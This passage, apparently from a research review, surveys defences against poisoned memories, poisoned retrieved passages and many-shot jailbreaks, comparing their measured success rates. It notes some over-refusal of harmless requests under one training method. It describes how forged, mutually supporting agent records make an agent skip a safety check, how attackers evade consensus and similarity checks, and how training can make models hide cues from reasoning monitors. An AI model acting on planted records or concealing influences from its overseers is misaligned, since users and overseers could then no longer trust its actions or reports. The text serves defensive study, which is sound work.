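Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, tested forged records that differ but support one another. Their attacker can write to the agent's memory and wants the agent to skip a safety check. The first three records indicate that the check is already complete, and ten more cite the earlier ones as precedent. In all 50 trials on each of three models, an agent that handles medical records imported patient data without validating it. The attack succeeded 52% of the time on an agent that answers questions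 and 48% of the time on one that shops online.

Karamchandani and colleagues attribute the lower rates to competing evidence. The question-answering agent could see two retrieved passages and the shopping agent three product listings, while the medical agent had no other evidence to compare with its memory. This explanation is plausible, but the tasks also differed in other ways, such as the number of choices the agent had. Adding one contrary record to the medical agent's memory would test the explanation better.

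They say that the first three records sometimes worked alone but were unreliable. Adding ten more increased both the number of forgeries and how much they supported one another, so the experiment doesn't show that the records had to agree. The share of planted records may also have been unusually high. The comparison run used an empty memory, and if the attacked run also started with one, every record in its memory was forged.

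### Answering from each passage separately

A defence can stop passages from reinforcing one another by never showing them to the model together. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes one such defence, RobustRAG, which has the model answer the question separately from each passage or small group of passages and discards any response of "I don't know". For multiple-choice questions, it then picks the most common answer.

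Free-text answers are harder to count because the same answer can be worded differently, as with "Everest" and "Mount Everest". One version of RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each response, counts each keyword at most once per response and keeps the frequent ones. The model then answers from those keywords without seeing the passages. Another version builds the answer one token at a time by adding up the probabilities the model assigns to the next token when it reads each passage separately. Both versions limit how much a single passage can influence the total.

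Suppose the system retrieves ten passages, and all the planted ones give the same wrong answer. The system's answer then depends on how many of the other passages contain the correct answer.

| Planted passages | Correct and planted votes if all honest passages have the answer | Correct and planted votes if 30% do |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 to 3, correct answer wins | about 2 to 3, planted answer wins |
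| 5 | 5 to 5, tie | 1 or 2 to 5, planted answer wins |
| 6 | 4 to 6, planted answer wins | about 1 to 6, planted answer wins |

In the first case, if the six planted passages each gave a different wrong answer, the correct answer would win by four votes to one. In the second case, two correct votes would beat three planted passages that disagreed with one another. With voting, the attacker therefore needs the planted passages to agree, even if agreement has no effect within a single prompt.

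Xiang and colleagues prove that the correct answer will win if its lead among the honest passages is larger than the number of planted ones. With three planted passages and seven honest ones that all give the correct answer, the lead is seven, so the correct answer wins. If two of the seven give the same wrong answer, the lead is only three, and the planted passages could add three votes to that wrong answer to create a tie at five votes each. If five of the ten passages are planted, the lead can't exceed five, so there is no guarantee.

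The proof holds whatever the planted passages contain, even if the attacker knows every detail of the defence. But it assumes a fixed limit on the number of planted passages. The basic version also assumes that these passages displace only the lowest-ranked honest ones, and that the model always gives the same output for the same input. Xiang and colleagues measured how often the guarantee applies by using test questions whose correct answers they already knew, so an operator can't make the same check on a new question. The vote also doesn't take into account who wrote each passage, so someone with six websites can have six votes.

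With one planted passage among ten, the defence's guarantee covered 71% of multiple-choice questions on Mistral-7B, compared with 81% accuracy without an attack. For short written answers, it covered between 26% and 38% of questions on two models. Real attacks succeeded less often than the guarantee allows, at most 15% of the time, compared with 37% to 100% without the defence. When half of the passages were planted, the guarantee covered no short-answer questions on Mistral-7B.

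Xiang and colleagues measured response times 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as with ordinary retrieval. Zhou and colleagues measured response times 11 to 12 times as long on Llama-3.1-8B, with eleven model calls per question. The difference may depend on how many of the calls run in parallel. Separate answers also lower accuracy on some questions, even without an attack. Llama's accuracy on HotpotQA, where answers often require facts from several passages, fell from 71% to 54%.

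*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) defends against planted documents by keeping the largest set of documents in which no two contradict each other. Its simulations assume that planted documents never contradict one another, because that is the worst case for the defence. Under that assumption, the defence held up until roughly 30% to 35% of the documents were planted.

### Removing passages that are too similar

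TrustRAG, the defence that Zhou and colleagues propose, instead treats close similarity between passages as a warning sign, because passages planted for the same question and the same wrong answer tend to have very similar embeddings. Its first stage divides the retrieved passages into two clusters and removes a cluster if it is unusually tight. A check on word overlap is meant to stop it from discarding legitimate passages that share a cluster with a single planted one.

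In the second stage, the model writes down relevant information from its training and compares it with the remaining passages. It discards conflicting or irrelevant material and answers from whichever source it judges more reliable. The table shows how often the attack from *PoisonedRAG* succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions.

| Planted passages out of five | No defence | RobustRAG | TrustRAG, first stage only | TrustRAG, both stages |
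|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 93% | 46% | 2% | 1% |
| 3 | 97% | 63% | 3% | 1% |
| 4 | 98% | 75% | 19% | 1% |
| 5 | 98% | 83% | 6% | 2% |

Each additional planted passage helps an attacker against RobustRAG. Adding a second passage makes the attack fail against TrustRAG's first stage, however, because the two passages form a cluster that this stage can filter out. A lone passage has nothing to cluster with and succeeds half the time.

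The second stage fills that gap, but it relies on what the model learned in training. Llama answered 70% of these questions correctly with no documents at all. With both stages active and all five passages planted, it answered 83% correctly, and most of those answers must have come from its training. The defence would probably be much weaker for questions about yesterday's news or a company's private records, which are among the main reasons to use retrieval.

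Zhou and colleagues also tried planted passages that varied in meaning, logic and style. On Mistral-Nemo-12B, the attack succeeded 8% of the time with five varied passages and 1% with five of the usual kind. Both stages of TrustRAG were active, so the 8% rate doesn't show that the clustering still worked. TrustRAG took about twice as long as ordinary retrieval, and its clustering step alone took 1.3 to 1.4 times as long.

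### Comparing a memory with its neighbours

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, apply a consensus test to agent memory. When the agent retrieves several records, the model explains separately how each one bears on the current task. The defence reduces each explanation to a chain of entities and relations, scores how far it departs from the others, and drops the record if the score is too high. It stores the rejected reasoning as a "lesson". Before the agent acts, the defence compares the agent's plan with these lessons and makes the agent reconsider if the plan is similar to them.

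The A-MemGuard paper reports that its defence reduced attack success by more than 95%, with little loss on ordinary tasks. The defence takes more work as the number of retrieved records grows, since each one needs its own explanation. Its threat model assumes that only a small fraction of the memory is malicious. Karamchandani and colleagues broke that assumption by planting records that cite one another, and their attack on the medical agent still succeeded every time with A-MemGuard running. On the other two agents, the defence only lowered the success rate from 52% to 46% and from 48% to 38%.

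*MAFIA* (2026) tested A-MemGuard independently and found that it also wrongly flags many honest records. The test mixed 90 planted records into a pool of honest medical ones and retrieved four records for each query. A-MemGuard's official code, running on GPT-5.4-mini, flagged 72% to 81% of the planted records it saw, but also 41% to 48% of the honest ones. At those rates, an agent that retrieved three honest records and one planted one would lose more than one honest record on average. Honest records about different patients or procedures can easily lead to different reasoning, so disagreement among them is weak evidence of an attack.

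The test also needs more than one record to form a consensus. When only one is retrieved, the version of A-MemGuard in *MemForm* (2026) skips the check. If forged records are in the majority, the lessons could make matters worse, because the defence would reject the honest reasoning and store it as a mistake to avoid.

### Disagreement and agreement as warning signs

Consensus checks flag items that disagree with the others, so an attacker can defeat them by planting enough agreeing items to form a majority. Similarity checks flag items that are too alike, so an attacker can defeat them with a single item, or with several that support the same claim in sufficiently different words. A majority of differently worded items from apparently separate sources could defeat both kinds of check, although this takes more work and more access.

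A consensus check favours honest sources that agree, but it may remove the one report that corrects a widespread error. A similarity check may remove honest sources because they agree. Metales and colleagues linked 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles to a near-copy from another outlet. News agencies, shared ownership and syndication accounted for most of these matches. Deleting a cluster of such articles could remove every accurate report from the prompt.

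Metales and colleagues instead keep one report from each group of copies, so that repeating a claim neither strengthens nor disqualifies it. Comparing the text finds reprints, but it missed every article that language models had reworded. So they also compared each report's names, dates and figures with those in an earlier, similar report, and treated the later report as a copy if fewer than 40% of these details were missing from the earlier one. This test caught 91% of the articles that phi4 had reworded, and 74% when phi4 had also added invented details. It wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports.

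They then inserted claims into a stream of about 15,000 real articles. Without the defence, phi4 accepted between 57% and 67% of the false claims. With one report per group, it accepted 9% when the attacker used copies, 14% with rewrites and 34% with rewrites that contained invented details. The defence reduced the share of true claims accepted by 2.4 percentage points on one model and 10 on the other.

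But the test recognised only 17% of real articles in which journalists had reworked material from a shared source. It also cannot detect separate sources that coordinate on a lie without copying each other, a problem that Metales and colleagues leave open. Comparing the texts alone cannot reliably distinguish such sources from honest ones.

Information from outside the text may help. Deshmukh and Das's *MemShield* looks for signs of coordination in the metadata of stored memories. But proof of origin is not enough. In *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026), attacks with forged reasoning succeeded 99% to 100% of the time even when the system required signed records, because a signature shows where a record came from, not whether it is true. That paper's own defence verifies what the agent did. It can expose a false record of a completed safety check, however many other records support it, but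 it can't check a claim about who runs a company.

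## Defences that act on the prompt

The operator of an application usually can't retrain its model, but can add text to every prompt or inspect the prompt before the model answers. Added text can push the model back towards its normal behaviour. Inspection can catch an attack before it works, and might do so more easily when the malicious examples agree, because few ordinary prompts contain a long run of examples that all show the same bad behaviour.

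### Refusals as counter-examples

Wei and colleagues proposed the basic defence in the same paper as their attack. The operator places a few harmful requests, each followed by a refusal, ahead of the user's message. If an attack's harmful examples are evidence that the assistant behaves badly, the refusals counter them with evidence that it is careful.

Their theory suggests that the defender has the easier job. Let λ be the weight of the harmful mode before any examples, Δ the least evidence that one example carries, and ε the permitted gap between the model's behaviour and that of the desired mode. These numbers of examples are then enough:

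harmful examples: (1/Δ)(log 2 + log 1/λ + log 1/ε)

refusals: (1/Δ)(log 2 + log 1/(1 − λ) + log 1/ε)

With λ = 0.01, Δ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the attacker needs ten examples and the defender needs six. But the second formula applies to a prompt that contains no attack. If ten harmful examples each add exactly Δ to the log-odds, they raise the weight of the harmful mode to about 99.5%, and the defender then needs eleven refusals. The theory therefore implies that the defender needs more refusals when the prompt contains more harmful examples.

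Wei and colleagues tested the two against each other on Vicuna-7B, with the refusals first and the harmful examples after them.

| Refusals | 1 harmful example | 5 harmful examples | 10 harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 45% | 87% |
| One | 2% | 38% | 59% |
| Two | 1% | 36% | 56% |

Adding one refusal to the prompt cut the strongest attack's success rate by 28 percentage points, but adding a second cut it by only 3 more. The defence worked better against an attack that appends an optimised string of characters to the request. Two refusals cut that attack's success rate on the same model from 60% to 4%.

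Anil and colleagues tried the defence on Claude 2.0 against a much longer attack. They put 20 refusals before 205 harmful examples, which lowered the attack's success rate only from 61% to 54%. Adding a warning before the attack that the coming question might be a trick, and a short reminder after the question, cut the rate to 2%. The paper's main text gives these as rates for deception, but its appendix describes 256 questions from all the categories, which fits the undefended rate of 61% better.

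The refusals appeared only at the start of the prompt, while the warning also appeared at the end, so this doesn't show that warnings are stronger than examples. A warning does have the advantage that it states what the model should do, as did the system message that protected Gemini in Liu and colleagues' tests. Anil and colleagues did not measure how often the warning made Claude refuse harmless requests.

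Both experiments used models from 2023. *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (2025) replaces the fixed refusals with retrieved safety examples. Its template puts four of them in the system prompt, where they still come before anything the attacker writes.

### One refusal at the end of the prompt

Chen and colleagues put the refusal at the end of the prompt instead. Their defence, SafeEnd, adds one fixed exchange after the target query, in which a request for help getting past security checks is followed by a short refusal. They view many-shot jailbreaking as temporary fine-tuning, which a refusal should counter by pushing the model's internal state back. They argue that one refusal can offset many harmful examples because safety training has taught the model to treat all harmful requests alike, which makes the push unusually strong.

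The table gives the success of many-shot attacks on HarmBench. The middle column is Wei and colleagues' defence with ten safety examples.

| Model | No defence | Ten safety examples | SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 55.0% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% | 34.0% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 9.7% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 9.8% | 4.2% |

The paper labels these as results for 32 harmful examples, but its text gives Qwen's undefended rate as 22.0% with 32 examples and 39.5% with 256. The first column may therefore show each open model's highest undefended rate, which would exaggerate the improvement at 32. The defended rates are more consistent. With SafeEnd, the attack's success rate on Llama stayed at about 4% or below from 32 examples to 256, so the defence did not have to be scaled up as harmful examples were added. SafeEnd also cut the success rate of two multi-turn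 attacks to 0% on all four models.

Ordinary performance barely changed. Llama's accuracy on school maths problems went from 78.1% to 77.8%, and its refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones rose from 9.0% to 9.2%. Qwen's refusals of everyday questions doubled from 1.6% to 3.2%. The extra text added about 0.05 seconds when the prompt had 64 examples.

Most of the effect seems to come from the refusal's position. Chen and colleagues put the same refusal exchange in three places in Llama's prompt. The attack succeeded 58.0% of the time when the exchange was at the start, 42.5% when it was among the harmful examples and 4.2% when it came after the query. Placing it at the start lowered the log-odds of success by at most 0.2, and moving it from there to after the query lowered them by a further 3.5.

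That is hard to reconcile with their theory. In their formula the pushes add up, so the same refusal should have the same effect wherever it appears. The formula also describes a shift in the model's state at the query, but models such as Llama process text from left to right, so a refusal placed after the query can't change their state there. It can only affect what comes later, including the point where the model begins its answer.

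Closeness to the query may not be what matters, either. Dai and Patel found that harmful examples work best next to the query, so a refusal there should also have more effect. But Chen and colleagues did not report a test with the refusal immediately before the query. A refusal at the very end of the prompt is also the last thing the model reads, and it separates the attacker's question from the answer. The reminder that helped protect Claude 2.0 was also at the end. A better test would compare a refusal just before the query, a refusal just after it and a harmless exchange just after it.

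The defence may also have benefited from its wording. Chen and colleagues chose harmful examples whose questions all begin with the same three words as the request in their safety example. The shared wording can't explain the results on the multi-turn attacks, which don't follow that format. More importantly, they did not test the defence against an attacker who knows about the fixed exchange and writes the query to get around it.

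### Adding examples only when a detector is unsure

Adding benign examples to every prompt can worsen a model's performance even when nobody is attacking. In *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, eight benign examples lowered the average score of Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on standard benchmarks from 79.1 to 76.8. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a detector that gives each input a harmfulness score between 0 and 1. The system leaves the prompt unchanged if the score is below a lower threshold and refuses if it is above an upper threshold. For scores in the middle, it inserts benign examples between the user's examples and the target query.

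They learn the thresholds from data by minimising

loss on ordinary questions + μ × loss on harmful ones

where the second loss is high when the model fails to give a safe response. They set μ to 0.7, because a value of 1 made the system safer but lowered its benchmark score by 1.4 points. They considered deleting harmful examples instead, but rejected this because it could disrupt legitimate prompts.

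These are the results for text attacks on Qwen3-VL-8B, with five added examples:

| Defence | Attack success | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.1% | 72.1 |
| Refusals, always added | 41.0% | 71.6 |
| Benign examples, always added | 36.5% | 70.3 |
| Gated defence | 24.4% | 71.5 |

The gated defence is 12 points better than always adding benign examples, but the gate doesn't account for all of the difference. With outright refusals switched off, the gated system let 30.1% of attacks succeed, which is still 6 points better than adding examples to every prompt. The gate can't have added examples to more prompts than that, but the two versions may have used different examples, since the always-on version paired its benign answers with adversarially altered images. The other 6 points came from outright refusals, which the full system gave to 21.5% of the harmful inputs. The gate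 more clearly benefits ordinary users, because it leaves most of their prompts unchanged.

Attackers can also target the detector itself. When they altered their inputs to lower its score, their success rate with text rose from 24.4% to 45.2% at the largest alteration tested. Hardening the detector reduced this to 39.2%. Attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time when benign examples were always added, which requires no detector. This could be the safer choice against a capable attacker, although Zhang and colleagues did not report how well it works against attacks adapted to it.

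A fixed set of benign examples may also work less well when the harmful ones cover many subjects. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with one query about tax evasion. The gated defence worked when the harmful examples came from two categories, but every defence failed when they came from four. A single query is weak evidence, but the result fits their finding that attacks are stronger when the examples share a behaviour and differ in topic. They suggest matching the benign examples to the categories of harm, but did not do so because it would require a more complex detector.

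### Filters that judge each item alone

Zhang and colleagues trained their detector on 1,040 separate inputs, half of them harmful and half ordinary questions about images. It therefore learned to recognise harmful requests but could not have learned to recognise a suspicious set of examples.

A perplexity filter, which blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability, has a similar limitation. It helps against strings of random-looking characters, but Wei and colleagues point out that harmful demonstrations are in ordinary language. In Chen and colleagues' tests, such a filter lowered the success rate of many-shot attacks on Llama only from 63.5% to 56.5%.

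Toxicity classifiers check content instead. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) notes that they work on overtly harmful text, but that jailbreaks often depend on how a model follows instructions and may contain no such text. A long list of answers to openly harmful requests should be easy to catch, unless harmless filler hides it. The insult attack is harder to catch if the filter checks only the user's innocent questions. A filter that checks items one at a time would not flag a correctly labelled film review with an extra sentence, or a note about Hitler's taste in music.

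Some newer detectors read the whole conversation. *Conf-Guard* (2026) deals with jailbreaks spread over several turns. One classifier it tests, WildGuard, reads a sequence of user and assistant messages and decides whether the request is harmful, whether the response is a refusal and whether the response is harmful. A classifier that sees the earlier turns can catch a request that is harmful only in context. But WildGuard does not judge whether the assistant really wrote the earlier replies, or whether those replies together push the assistant towards one behaviour.

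### Signs that belong to the whole set

Few defences seem to score a prompt's demonstrations as a set, and most of the signals they could use come from research with other aims. The simplest signal is repetition, but a count of user and assistant turns inside one prompt is easy to evade because many-shot attacks also work with other labels. The strongest attacks vary the topic, so comparing the examples by meaning may show them to be no more alike than the turns of an ordinary conversation.

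A better signal might be whether the replies depart from the model's normal conduct in the same way. A defender with access to the model's probabilities could estimate the total evidence in the Bayesian sum by scoring every reply with and without an instruction to be abusive, then adding up the differences. The total would be large only if many replies leaned the same way. However, the defender would have to guess in advance which bad behaviour to look for.

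In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) found a signal that requires no such guess. The signal is entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words. Models trained as assistants had three to four times lower entropy on their own text than on other text. When five large models read one another's answers to the same 20 prompts, each had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The effect was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and grew with size. Entropy also rose when Llama-3.1-70B read text it had written in a different persona, so abusive replies might stand out even if an attacker had obtained them from the target model. Asvin G. and Lindsey did not test this as a defence, and replies that a developer wrote by hand would probably raise entropy too.

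Another defence removes each example in turn and checks whether the answer changes. Jiao and colleagues found that one corrupted example among several honest ones can mislead a model, so this defence should work well in that case, but it should work badly when all the examples agree. In the earlier worked example, 32 insults brought the log-odds of the abusive mode to +18. Removing one leaves them at +17.25, and the model is still almost certain to be abusive, so each insult looks unimportant.

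Checking 205 examples this way would also take 205 extra runs. Removing them all at once takes only one extra run and would reveal the attack's effect, but good examples change the answer too, so the change alone wouldn't show that the examples were malicious. A defender could have the model answer from each example separately and take a vote, as some systems do with retrieved documents, but the model could then no longer learn tasks that require several examples.

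### Whether a model can recognise its own turns

If an attacker has faked the chat history, the model might detect that the earlier replies aren't its own. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this with trivial preferences, such as preferring independent games to blockbusters. They chose questions that a model always answered the same way, then inserted text that gave the opposite answer. When asked whether any of its text came from elsewhere, Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never flagged untouched text.

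The rate was lowest for a fabricated earlier turn, the case most like a faked history. In 28% of those cases, the model returned to its usual preference but still accepted the false turn as its own. The model can therefore resist an inserted turn without recognising that it was inserted, so a defence that relied on the model's reports would underestimate its resistance.

How well models detect inserted text depends heavily on how the operator asks. With the most effective prompting, Opus 4.5 caught 95% of insertions into its reasoning. Warning models in advance also helped, but it led them to disown more of the text they had written themselves. Models continuing a conversation without a question or warning almost never mentioned that someone had replaced a turn.

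Insertions may be easier to spot when they are more harmful. When the inserted turns showed the assistant already taking seriously misaligned actions, Opus 4.5 disowned them 88% of the time. But Wang and colleagues had no genuine transcripts of that kind, so they couldn't measure false alarms, and the model may have been rejecting the conduct without recognising that the text had been inserted. Some of its judgements rested on superficial clues, including hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added. Detection fell when the examples were written to imitate the model's own responses, a weakness that an attacker with ordinary access could exploit.

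These experiments did not use hundreds of forged turns that all agree. A longer forgery gives the model more chances to detect it. If the model had an independent 9% chance of detecting each of ten forged turns, it would detect at least one about 61% of the time. But the chances are unlikely to be independent, and a long, consistent history might instead lead the model to treat the forged behaviour as its own.

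An operator who stores the conversation can detect any change by comparing the prompt with the stored copy, without relying on the model's judgment. A provider can't require every customer's prompt to match a stored copy, because developers often write earlier assistant turns themselves as examples.

### Legitimate prompts that look like attacks

Many useful prompts contain a large number of similar examples, so a strict limit on their number would make models less useful. The table shows where each check is likely to go wrong.

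| Check | Attacks it is likely to miss | Legitimate prompts it may block |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content in each item | Harmless facts that imply a persona; triggers with correct labels | Abusive posts that a moderation team has labelled |
| Repeated format or meaning | One planted example; varied topics and layouts | Hundreds of translations or labelled complaints |
| Departure from normal conduct | Harmful behaviour in the model's usual style | Lines for a rude character in a game |
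| Effect of removing one example | Large sets that all agree | A rare case that corrects the model |
| The model's recognition of its own turns | Close imitations; planted documents and tool results | Replies written by a developer or another model |

A detector would avoid some of these errors if it examined the inputs and replies separately. A moderation team's examples have abusive inputs and neutral labels, whereas the insult attack has innocent questions and abusive replies. A detector that looked for shared harm only in the replies would therefore pass the moderation examples and flag the attack. It would also flag the rude game character, so the developer would need a way to declare that the rudeness is intended. An attacker who had taken over the developer's account could make the same declaration.

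## Training models to resist demonstrated behaviour

Filtering a prompt or adding refusals to it leaves the model unchanged. A developer can instead train the model to respond less to examples of bad behaviour, but the model should still learn from good ones. Anil and colleagues suspect that it learns from both through the same mechanism. If so, training that weakens harmful in-context learning may also weaken the useful kind.

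### Fine-tuning and the power law

Anil and colleagues first tested the many-shot attack during a chat model's ordinary training. They measured the likelihood of a harmful reply at several points during supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good replies. Both kinds of training made harmful replies less likely when the prompt contained no examples, but adding examples still raised the likelihood about as quickly as before. In the power law C·n⁻ᵅ + K, training increased C and left α roughly the same.

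They then trained directly against the attack. In the supervised version, they trained the model to reply harmlessly after up to ten harmful examples and tested it with up to 30. In the reinforcement learning version, they trained a smaller model from the Claude 2.0 family, replacing its usual harmlessness prompts with attacks of up to ten examples. Both versions again raised the intercept but not the slope.

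With K at zero and α at 0.5, as in the earlier worked example, doubling C means an attacker needs four times as many examples. This may be enough protection for a model that accepts only short prompts. But the attacker can combine the examples with another jailbreak. Anil and colleagues found that one such combination made harmful replies more likely at every prompt length they tested. If the second jailbreak halved C, it would cancel the whole benefit of the training.

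Raising K would give more lasting protection. If K were 3, the typical probability of the harmful reply could not exceed about 5%, however many examples the attacker added. Anil and colleagues saw no significant change in K either. They think a different kind of fine-tuning might work, but expect that one without unwanted side effects would be hard to find.

### Longer attacks and invented speaker labels

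Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, had more success fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 examples. Some were attacks containing 8 to 65 insulting replies or 8 to 49 answers to harmful requests, and each attack ended with an appropriate reply. The rest were ordinary conversations and a few number puzzles, included to preserve the model's other abilities.

The study also covered input sanitisation, in which an operator strips the special markers that separate user turns from assistant turns out of anything a user submits. An attacker then has to invent speaker labels and put the whole fake dialogue inside one user message. Half of the attacks in the training data took this form.

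The table gives the share of replies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged inappropriate, with 100 attacks per condition. Each attack contained 48 examples, except in the third set of harmful requests, where each contained 28. The second and third sets came from sources that Ackerman and Panickssery did not use in training.

| Test set | Original model | Original model, input sanitisation | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, input sanitisation |
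|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, first set | 44% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Harmful requests, second set | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmful requests, third set | 21% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Insults | 96% | 73% | 0% | 1% |

Input sanitisation alone stopped nearly all the harmful answers but left most of the insults. Fine-tuning stopped nearly all of both.

The separate effects of fine-tuning and input sanitisation are clearer in the slopes, where a negative value means that the bad reply becomes more likely as the attacker adds examples. For insults, the slope was −0.013 in the original model, with or without sanitisation. Fine-tuning alone changed it to +0.001, and fine-tuning with sanitisation changed it to +0.005, so adding insults no longer helped the attacker. For harmful requests, sanitisation flattened the slope, and fine-tuning generally flattened it more. On the first set, however, the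 slope was still −0.011 after fine-tuning and −0.013 with both measures.

Ackerman and Panickssery think their fine-tuning worked better because the training data included attacks with invented labels. They report that without such attacks, the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set. The length of the training attacks is another possible reason. Anil and colleagues trained on attacks of up to 10 examples and tested with up to 30, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks at least as long as any they tested.

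Their result therefore overturns only part of the earlier pessimism. Fine-tuning can flatten the slope, at least on a small model and over the attack lengths it was trained on, but it may not protect against much longer attacks, which were the main worry. On the first set of harmful requests, Ackerman and Panickssery project that the fine-tuned model would start giving harmful answers at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They describe this as four times the model's context window, but Kim and colleagues ran the same model on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that training on longer attacks might raise the limit, but they did not test this.

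The benefit of sanitisation may also shrink in larger models. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that their model resisted the invented labels partly because it couldn't interpret them. On Claude 2.0, a larger model, unfamiliar labels seemed to make the attack slightly stronger.

Some of the training attacks used the same invented labels throughout, while others kept changing them. Ackerman and Panickssery report that the two styles were about equally effective, but it is unclear whether they mean as attacks or as training material. If they mean as attacks, the examples did not need to agree in format.

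### Effects on ordinary in-context learning

To check that the fine-tuned model could still learn from examples, Ackerman and Panickssery gave it strings of 16 ones and zeros, each followed by the matching sequence of "odds" and "evens". They didn't explain the task, so the model had to infer it from 1 to 64 examples. It did about as well as the original model.

The fine-tuned model also kept its other abilities. It refused fewer harmless requests than the original, and its score on a standard test of conversation fell from 7.85 to 7.73 out of 10, which is well within the margin of error. However, the model lost some of its style. After a long run of ordinary exchanges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the original model's reply as better a little over half the time and the fine-tuned model's as better less than a quarter of the time, although it rated neither model's replies as inappropriate.

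The test with ones and zeros is good evidence that the training left the general ability intact. But it is an easy case, because nothing about the task looks like misconduct and the training data included similar puzzles. A full test of the training's side effects would also need harder cases, in which a legitimate prompt contains examples that depart from the model's normal conduct, such as sample lines for a rude character in a game. A model that has learned to stay polite after 48 insulting replies may be unable to write that character.

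Developers also have reasons to train models to follow examples more closely. Symbol tuning, for instance, made models follow reversed labels more readily. A developer who wants a model to learn unusual tasks from a few examples may also make it easier to steer with malicious ones, unless the training teaches the model which examples to disregard.

### Consistency between two prompts

Consistency training teaches a model to respond the same way to a clean prompt and to a version of it that adds something that shouldn't affect the answer, such as a hint from the user or a role-play meant to get past safeguards. "Consistency" here means that the model's responses to the two prompts match, not that the examples inside a prompt agree with one another.

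*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees et al., 2024) introduced the output-level version. Training a model to ignore one source of bias made it less susceptible to eight others. The method needs a version of the prompt without the bias, which can't always be written. For example, a multiple-choice question has to list its options in some order.

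Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied this method to jailbreaks and compared it with a second one. In the output-level method, the model first answers the clean prompt. The researchers then train it to give the same answer y to the wrapped prompt, by minimising

−log P(y | wrapped prompt)

The activation-level method trains the model's internal states instead. It minimises the squared distance between the model's states on the wrapped prompt and its states on the clean one, over the text that both prompts share at the end. Both methods used between 830 and 1,330 pairs in which the model had refused the clean request but answered the wrapped one.

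These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first two rows are attack success rates on two collections of jailbreaks, and the last two are the shares of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered.

| Test | Before training | Output-level | Activation-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClearHarm attacks | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
| WildguardTest attacks | 47.2% | 8.4% | 24.0% |
| XSTest harmless requests | 89.5% | 77.9% | 81.4% |
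| WildJailbreak harmless requests | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |

The output-level method stopped far more attacks, but the model then refused about a quarter of the harmless requests in one collection. The two collections of harmless requests contain only 86 and 105 requests, so the exact refusal rate is uncertain. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding examples of harmless requests with helpful answers to the training data would reduce these refusals, but they tested the methods without such data.

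The training attacks included role-play, text added before or after the request, and harmful requests hidden in a long list of harmless ones. These lists made the prompts long, but they didn't show an assistant complying with any of the requests. None of the attacks described includes a series of demonstrations, so the large drop in the table may not apply to many-shot jailbreaking.

The method would be easy to adapt, with the target query alone as the clean prompt and the same query after 200 harmful examples as the wrapped prompt. But when the examples are useful, the developer wants the two answers to differ. Four translated sentences, for example, should affect how the model translates a fifth. Someone would have to decide which sets of examples the model should ignore, and the model would have to learn the distinction well enough to apply it to new sets.

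### Wrong examples and planted answers

In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing consistency training on demonstrations. They used multiple-choice questions with six kinds of misleading cue. In one, several examples with wrong answers came before the question. In another, a black square marked the correct option in every example but a wrong option in the final question. For a third, they put a wrong answer in the assistant's previous turn and asked the model to explain its reasoning.

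They trained Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B on only one kind of cue, an argument for a wrong answer, and tested them on all six. Output-level training made Llama follow the other five kinds less often on average. It did not significantly improve GPT-OSS on average, mainly because the model became significantly more likely to stick to a wrong answer planted in a fabricated assistant turn. This is worrying for anyone who wants to use the method against faked chat histories.

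The training also made both models less likely to mention the cue when it had changed their answer. Answers to a clean prompt never mention a cue, so a model that learns to reproduce them also learns not to mention one. Anyone monitoring the model's written reasoning would find it harder to tell that an attack had worked.

Imran and colleagues propose a method that rewards only the final choice. The model answers each prompt many times, with and without the cue. Let p be the share of answers that match the cue when it is present, and p₀ the share that match it when it is absent. Each answer to the prompt with the cue receives the reward

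−(p − p₀)(T − p)

where T is 1 if the answer matches the cue and 0 if it doesn't. If p is 40% and p₀ is 5%, a matching answer receives −0.21 and any other answer receives +0.14. The model is free to discuss the cue in its reasoning, because the reward takes no account of it.

This method made both models follow the untrained kinds of cue less often, on average. It did not significantly reduce how often either model mentioned any of these kinds of cue. It needed 64 training questions, compared with at least 2,000 for the output-level method, but the models had to answer each version of a question 128 times.

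The experiments used several examples per prompt rather than hundreds, and the examples showed ordinary wrong answers rather than harmful behaviour. The questions were also so hard that both models got fewer than a quarter right without any cue, and when a model can't work out the right answer, little steers it away from the one the examples suggest. Gautam and colleagues used longer sets, of up to 32 facts about a person, when they applied consistency training to persona drift. Those facts imply a character, whereas a many-shot attack shows the misconduct directly.

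### Training models to rank their sources

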